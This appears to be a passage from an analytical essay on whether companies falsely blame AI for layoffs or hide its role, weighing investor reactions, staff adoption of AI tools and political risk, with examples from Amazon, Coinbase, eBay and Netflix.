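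It is less certain whether investors reward the AI explanation. Molly Kinder's description of it as "investor-friendly" is an expert's judgment, and the hiring managers were reporting what they believed about their audience. A proper test would compare share prices just after layoffs that companies blamed on AI with prices just after similar layoffs that they didn't blame on AI. It would also have to exclude companies that published financial results on the same day, since profits usually matter more to investors than layoffs do.

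Investors may also prefer some AI explanations for layoffs to others. They can expect higher profit if AI saves wages, but cutting jobs to fund AI reminds them how much the company is spending. Amazon's investors were already worried about that spending in October, so an executive there might reasonably have concluded that mentioning AI again would not help.

The survey finding that 60% of executives had cut staff in anticipation of AI suggests that over-optimism may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. The 60% is a share of executives, not of layoffs, so it might include both an executive who left two posts empty because a chatbot was coming and one who dismissed 2,000 people.

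AI washing, in which a company falsely blames AI for layoffs, is a poor fit for the October cuts because none of the three companies gave AI as a reason. If investors like that explanation as much as its critics believe, all three passed up an easy way to please them. Some reporters did connect the cuts to AI, but the term applies to a company's own claims.

### The case that companies play AI down

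Companies also have reasons to say less about AI than they know, as the alarm over Andy Jassy's June 2025 forecast showed. Employees who expect a tool to take their jobs may leave or avoid using it.

The second risk is that blaming AI for layoffs can discourage the remaining engineers from using it. He and colleagues found that output rose only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and that most of the gain came with continued use. A company therefore needs its engineers to keep practising with the tools, as Amazon urged its engineers to do in a memo on October 27. If Amazon had blamed AI for the next day's cuts, which fell mainly on software developers, it would have given those who remained a good reason to ignore the memo.

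Companies also have a political reason to be cautious about attributing layoffs to AI. If they report automation as a cause on New York's layoff form, the admission becomes an official record that a legislator could cite when campaigning for new taxes or rules. None of the early notices had a box ticked, which is consistent with companies hiding AI's role, but also with AI not yet having replaced the people they were dismissing.

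Fear of a backlash evidently doesn't stop every company from linking job cuts to AI. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, and its chief executive discussed this openly. Other American employers also named AI when they announced cuts in November. Such fear may deter Amazon more, because its layoffs attract far more attention than most.

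If a mention of AI is taken as evidence that AI caused a cut, and silence as evidence that the company is hiding AI's role, no company statement could count against this theory. To be tested, the theory needs a prediction that could turn out false, such as that a company hiding AI's role from its staff would still hint at the savings to investors, who have more reason to welcome them.

The October evidence doesn't support that prediction. Press accounts of what eBay and Netflix told investors around that time mention no savings on staff from AI, and Jassy had passed up a chance to claim such savings in 2025. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because employees and reporters can also listen to earnings calls, so an executive who wanted to keep AI out of the news would avoid mentioning it there too.
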